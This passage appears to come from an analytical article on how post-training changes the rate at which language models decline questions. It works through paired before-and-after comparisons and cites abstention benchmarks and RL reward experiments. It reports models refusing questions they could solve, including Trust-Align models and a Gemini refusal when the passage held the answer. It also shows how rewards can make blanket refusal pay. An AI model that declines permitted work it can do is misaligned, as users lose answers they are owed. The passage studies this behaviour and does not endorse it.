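The cause of refusals is much harder to infer from their pattern. Qwen2.5-7B declined about half of its answerable questions before Che and colleagues trained it, because the prompt offered that option. Under the same reward, Granite declined none of the MATH problems or 81 per cent of them, depending on its earlier fine-tuning. A tester who saw only the final version of either model could easily attribute its refusals to the wrong stage of training.

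The tester can estimate the model's chance of being right on each question by forcing it to answer several times. If refusals become common below about 80 per cent in each of arithmetic, logic and history, an error penalty of around 4 is a plausible explanation. But fine-tuning on examples that pair "I don't know" with questions the model got wrong could also link refusals to difficulty. A collapsed model shows no such cut-off because it declines easy and hard questions alike.

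Refusals in released models may also take a different form. Che and colleagues' models chose between two symbols at the start of a response, and the other experiments mostly used a fixed phrase such as "I don't know". A released model can hedge, change the subject or give up after a page of reasoning, and none of these experiments shows how RL affects such responses. The researchers also chose rewards to produce or study abstention. Their results show that RL can make a small model decline problems it can solve, but not how often the rewards used for released models have this effect.

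## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

Developers sometimes publish copies of a model from before and after a stage of post-training. A tester can give both copies the same questions and see which answers differ. This is close to a controlled experiment, although the tester can't rerun the training with a different reward.

### Sorting the changed answers

Suppose a small model takes a 200-question test before and after RL, and its accuracy falls from 60 to 42.5 per cent. The tester sorts the questions by what happened to each one:

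| | Right after | Wrong after | Declined after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Not right before | 15 | 20 | 45 | 80 |
| Total | 85 | 30 | 85 | 200 |

The 70 questions that the model got right both times don't affect the change. The rest of the calculation is:

change in accuracy = (not right before, right after) − (right before, declined after) − (right before, wrong after)

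Here the change in accuracy is 15/200 − 40/200 − 10/200, or −17.5 percentage points. New refusals lowered the score by 20 points and new mistakes lowered it by 5, while newly solved questions raised it by 7.5. The later copy declined 85 questions, but the earlier copy had failed to answer 45 of those correctly, so declining those 45 did not lower accuracy.

The tester needs the record for each question, because the totals fit very different explanations. Of the 200 questions, the earlier copy got 120 right and the later copy declined 85, so the later copy could have declined anywhere from 5 to 85 questions that the earlier copy got right. New refusals could therefore have lowered the score by 2.5 to 42.5 points.

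Chance also moves questions between the cells. A model that solves a problem on 60 per cent of its attempts will get it right on one run and wrong on the next 24 per cent of the time, even with no training in between. The opposite change is equally likely, so the two tend to cancel in the total, but both make the separate terms look larger than they are. Running the earlier copy twice shows how many changes to expect from chance. Sampling several answers to each question and comparing average scores reduces the problem.

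The refusal term measures what the earlier copy could do. The later copy may have both learned to decline a problem and lost the method for solving it, so the tester still has to make it answer those 40 questions.

### Two models trained to decline

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides the figures for a calculation of this kind. Its benchmark consists of 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, and models are given five passages retrieved from a wiki. The wiki can answer 700 of the questions. A model should decline the other 300, which are about features added later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides.

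Two of the models tested, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, are versions of Qwen2.5 that their developers trained to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. After this training, the 3B model correctly abstained on 89.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 per cent for its starting model. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by more than half.

| | Trust-Align 3B | Trust-Align 7B |
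|---|---|---|
| Starting model's accuracy | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Accuracy after training | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Answerable questions declined after training | 395 of 700 | 401 of 700 |
| Starting model's accuracy on those questions | 43.2% | 52.4% |

The first two rows are averages over all 700 answerable questions, with refusals scored as zero, while the last row covers only the questions the trained model declined. For the 3B model, refusals therefore account for 43.2 × 395/700, or 24.4, of the 26.4 points lost, which is about 92 per cent. For the 7B model, they account for 30.0 of 33.4 points, or about 90 per cent. These are shares of points lost, not exact counts of questions, because partly correct answers can earn half marks.

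The remaining 2 points for the 3B model come from the 305 questions it still attempted. Thakur and colleagues describe its accuracy on attempted questions (52.2 per cent) as about the same as its starting model's (50.3 per cent). But the starting model attempted nearly all 700 questions, including many that the trained model did not attempt. The starting model must have scored about 56.7 per cent on the same 305 questions to reach its overall average, so the trained model was about 4.5 points worse on them. The same calculation for the 7B model gives a fall from about 65.3 to 57.4 per cent.

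The 395 questions that Trust-Align 3B declined were only slightly harder than the full set for the other models in the study, which averaged 65.7 per cent on the declined questions and 68.5 per cent overall. The search also returned the passage each question was based on for 91 per cent of the full set, missing about 63. Even if the model declined all of those, it declined at least 332 questions for which it had the right passage.

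This is strong evidence that post-training can lower a small model's score mainly through refusals. It isn't evidence about RL, because Trust-Align uses preference optimisation. The task was also mostly reading, and the benchmark accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which Trust-Align trains models not to use. Thakur and colleagues didn't make the trained models answer the questions they had declined, so the 43.2 per cent shows what the 3B model could do before training and only suggests what it could do afterwards.

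### When the prompt changes too

The same study includes a model that did go through RL, the 3-billion-parameter Abstain-R1, which learned to identify missing information. It scored 44.9 per cent on the answerable questions and attempted 73.1 per cent of them. Its starting model scored 49.1 per cent and attempted about 98 per cent.

The prompt accounts for about 22 of the 25 points of lost coverage, and the training, which included demonstrations as well as RL, accounts for fewer than 3. Thakur and colleagues ran the starting model with their own prompt but Abstain-R1 with the one its developers had used. When they gave the starting model the developers' prompt too, it attempted only 75.9 per cent of the questions.

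Turning on a model's reasoning mode can have an equally large effect without any training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, can reason at length before answering or skip that step. It attempted 78.7 per cent of the answerable questions without reasoning and 96.0 per cent with it, and its accuracy rose from 56.8 to 69.7 per cent. Accuracy on attempted questions barely changed, from 72.2 to 72.6 per cent, so nearly all the gain came from answering more often. In one refusal, the model wrote that the passages didn't identify which mob scares cave spiders, although the first passage stated that armadillos do.

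A before-and-after comparison should use the same prompt, mode, length limit and grader for both copies of the model. If the post-trained copy needs a special prompt, the tester should run both copies with both prompts.

### Ordinary reasoning training tends to reduce refusals

In theory, the usual RLVR reward should make refusals rarer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

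Four models were tested before and after RL on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two sets contained mathematics problems with faults such as a missing or ambiguous fact, and the third contained factual questions. Refusal rates fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80 per cent. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent before RL and 8 per cent after. The other three models refused at most 1 per cent of that set after RL.

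Song and colleagues then repeated the training with 10 per cent of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused: ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable | School mathematics accuracy: ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
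| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |

The smallest model hardly changed when 10 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable, and learned to refuse only when 30 per cent were. For the other three, a modest change in the data reversed the effect of RL on refusals. Two RL runs with the same algorithm and almost the same problems can therefore produce models with opposite refusal habits.

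Adding more unanswerable problems could also teach a model to refuse problems it can solve. Suppose a share u of the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which. If it has a chance q of solving an answerable one, answering everything earns (1 − u)q on average and refusing everything earns u. Refusing everything earns more when q is below u/(1 − u).

| Unanswerable share of training | Refusing everything is better when q is below |
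|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

When half the problems are unanswerable, a model that can't distinguish them from answerable ones always does at least as well by refusing, even though the reward doesn't penalise wrong answers. Real models can partly tell them apart, which weakens the effect. In the experiment, raising the share of unanswerable problems from zero to 50 per cent lowered average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55 to 45 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 per cent for the Llama model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50 and 53 per cent at every mix.

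The accuracy figures count refusals and wrong answers alike, so those falls could be due to either or both. Faulty training problems may have added to the refusals. An AI model wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers checked 300 of them and found about 13 per cent defective. If some of the defective ones could still be solved, training rewarded the model for declining solvable problems.

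### Which stage changed the habit

*AbstentionBench* offers a finer comparison because it tested Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1 with a published checkpoint from each stage of post-training. The table shows average accuracy and abstention recall, which is how often the model abstained on questions that required it.

| Stage | 8B: accuracy | 8B: recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: recall |
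|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Direct preference optimization | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Preference training raised recall by 10 points in both sizes, and RLVR then lowered it by 2 points in the small model and 1 point in the large one. That drop is in the same direction as in the results of Song and colleagues, but it is tiny. The judge that labelled the responses agreed with human labels only 88 per cent of the time, and each size had only one training run. A tester who found many refusals in the final 8B model would have more reason to suspect preference training than RLVR.

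Questions that lacked necessary context, such as a mathematics problem with a missing number, were an exception to the averages. Recall on these questions dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few of them.

The benchmark's better-known result is a 24-point average drop in recall in two larger reasoning models. Recall fell from 66 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 46 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and from 71 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B to 43 per cent for s1.1-32B. But the developers of both reasoning models used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models. The drops therefore show that learning to imitate long reasoning can lower recall, but they are little evidence about the effects of RL itself.

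Similar caution applies to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares instruction-tuned and reasoning versions from six model families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The instruction-tuned versions did better at abstaining than at answering, whereas the reasoning versions did worse at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, but some pairs also differ in other ways. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was compared with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model, but the two were trained separately from the same base model.

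The reasoning models often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, then continued reasoning. RL with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7 per cent on average, and the models still answered complete questions well. RL can therefore raise or lower refusal rates in models that already reason, depending on the reward.

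Some of the effect may come from reasoning itself. Thakur and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in 13 models without changing their parameters. With no retrieved passages, switching it on lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 points on average. More than half of the lost abstentions became claims that the thing in the question didn't exist. With retrieved passages, the average drop was only 0.9 points, and the six Qwen3 models abstained more often when they reasoned. Evaluators should therefore test the effects of training and reasoning mode separately.

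### Hard problems that models don't decline

Those experiments used questions with no answer. A problem that has an answer the model can't reach is a closer match for an ordinary reasoning test. Guan, Zeng and colleagues studied such problems in another 2026 paper called *Knowing When to Quit*, unrelated to the one by Davidov and colleagues. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 9 can make 24 as 3 × 5 + 9. The puzzle gets harder with more numbers.

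Five models, the smallest of which was Qwen3-8B, attempted puzzles with three to eight numbers. With an ordinary prompt, four of the models never declined, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, expressed doubt in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Qwen3-8B got more than 65 per cent of the eight-number puzzles wrong without declining any. Most failures were plausible-looking solutions with a hidden error, such as using a number twice. Most of the rest were attempts that never ended.

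Prompting the models to admit when they couldn't solve a puzzle helped a little, but more than 80 per cent of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles remained, and the prompt caused some unnecessary refusals. Guan and colleagues sampled several responses to each puzzle from Qwen3-32B and counted the puzzle as solvable if more than half were right. By that measure, the model refused a solvable puzzle in 3.4 per cent of cases and answered an unsolvable one in 20 per cent. The share of solvable puzzles it refused rose from 0 to 10 per cent as difficulty increased, so even a model that refuses too rarely overall can lose some right answers by refusing.

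The study shows that reasoning models in common use rarely decline hard problems. It did not compare them with copies from before RL, so it does not show which stage of training caused this.

Guan and colleagues taught small models to refuse. They scored right answers +1, refusals 0 and wrong answers −1, but the models never refused, so training had no refusals to reinforce. So they rewrote each failed attempt to end in a refusal and added it to the training batch. Among Qwen3-8B's unsuccessful responses, the share that gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5 to 7.0 per cent. They report that accuracy held up, which suggests that the new refusals mostly replaced wrong answers.

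### What to expect when the reward is unknown

Developers often say that they used RL but don't publish the reward. If a tester knows only that a model scored badly and had some RL on mathematics, the evidence above suggests that refusals learned in RL are an unlikely cause, because the usual reward discourages them. Wrong answers are the most likely cause, and truncated answers are the next most likely.

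Finding many refusals in the responses raises the odds that the RL reward favoured declining in some way. Suppose one in five RL runs on small reasoning models uses such a reward, and 30 per cent of the resulting models decline half of a test. Suppose also that 3 per cent of models trained with the ordinary reward decline as often, because of refusals that survive from earlier stages. Before the tester reads the responses, the odds are 4 to 1 against a reward that favours declining. A model is ten times as likely to decline half of the test under such a reward, so if it does, the odds become 10 to 4 in favour.

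These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the first one. If only one run in twenty used such a reward, the odds would still be 19 to 10 against it. A published description of the training data could be more conclusive than this calculation, especially if it shows an error penalty, a large share of unanswerable problems or fine-tuning examples that end in "I don't know".

### The cost of safety training

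Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also lower its reasoning scores. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports this effect in a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which is much larger than a small model. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09 points after training on safety examples whose responses included reasoning, and by 30.91 points after training on short, direct refusals.

Both versions used supervised fine-tuning, so neither result shows that RL lowers accuracy. Average accuracy also doesn't distinguish problems the model declined from problems it got wrong. Training on short refusals might make a model decline harmless problems, but it might equally teach the model to reason too briefly before answering. Sheikh's drilled model lost most of its mathematics score after brief training on answers that showed no working, and it wasn't refusing. The paired table would separate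 these explanations if the grader labels refusals separately from wrong answers. Safety refusals usually depend on subject matter, so an equally large loss on plain algebra would also suggest damage to the model's reasoning.

### When RL makes the hardest problems harder

A model can also do worse after RL even though it had the ability at the start and isn't refusing. Kim and colleagues compared RLVR with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's solutions. They found that RLVR raised accuracy on easier questions and lowered it on the hardest.

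Suppose a test has 80 easier problems, which a small model solves on 60 per cent of its attempts, and 20 hard ones, which it solves on 5 per cent. After RLVR, the rates are 95 and 1 per cent. Average accuracy rises from 49 to about 76 per cent, even though the model now does worse on the hard problems. Its chance of solving a hard problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from over 99 per cent to about 63.

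One plausible reason is that hard problems have little influence on training. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight responses to it contain no right answer. Easier problems therefore produce most of the useful signal, and training can make the methods that work on them more likely while making the rarer methods that hard problems need less likely.

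In the paired table, this loss appears under "right before, wrong after". A tester who looked only at the post-trained copy would call it missing ability. Requiring an answer wouldn't help, because the model already answers. Sampling both copies many times can reveal the loss.

The tester needs fresh samples for this comparison. A problem with a true success rate of 0.4 per cent has about a 36 per cent chance of producing no right answer in 256 samples. If the tester selects problems that the earlier copy solved once in 256 attempts, many will appear unsolvable in the next batch even if nothing has changed. Sampling the earlier copy again on the selected problems shows how large this effect is.

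### Problems with the earlier copy

A base model's score often understates what the model can do, so it can be a poor baseline for this comparison. The Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 42 per cent on the answerable questions in *AbstentionBench*, and supervised fine-tuning raised that to 65. Part of the gain probably reflects learning to follow instructions and answer in the expected form. If later training taught the model to decline some questions, a comparison with the base model could miss the resulting drop in score, because better formatting would offset it.

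Base models also decline to answer some questions. The same 8B base model abstained on 44 per cent of the questions it should have declined, before anyone had trained it to follow instructions or rewarded it for caution. Internet text includes many examples of people saying they don't know. The two base models in Song and colleagues' experiment could also refuse before RL when the prompt invited them to. Finding refusals in a finished model therefore doesn't show that post-training created them.

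A base model may also react differently from its post-trained version to the same prompt. Thakur and colleagues found that an instruction to answer only from the supplied passage made six models decline 33 to 78 per cent of answerable questions, compared with 5 to 19 per cent under their usual prompt. Many of those refusals correctly followed the instruction, because the single passage supplied was often the wrong one. If post-training makes a model better at obeying such an instruction, it will refuse more often even if its willingness to answer hasn't otherwise changed. Repeating the comparison with a prompt that doesn't mention declining would help to separate better obedience from a change in willingness to answer.

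A copy saved immediately before RL avoids most of these problems, but many developers publish only the base and final models, with several training stages between them. Comparing those two can show that post-training changed how often the model declines, but not whether RL caused the change.

Developers can make comparisons that outside testers can't. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, describes using helpful-only checkpoints, which are versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and screening test transcripts. A helpful-only version of a small model could show whether safety refusals were lowering its score on chemistry problems. It might still output "I don't know" as often as the released version, because removing safety training doesn't necessarily remove abstention. The two versions may also differ in ability if they were trained separately,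 so developers still need to read the transcripts to find out which failures were refusals.
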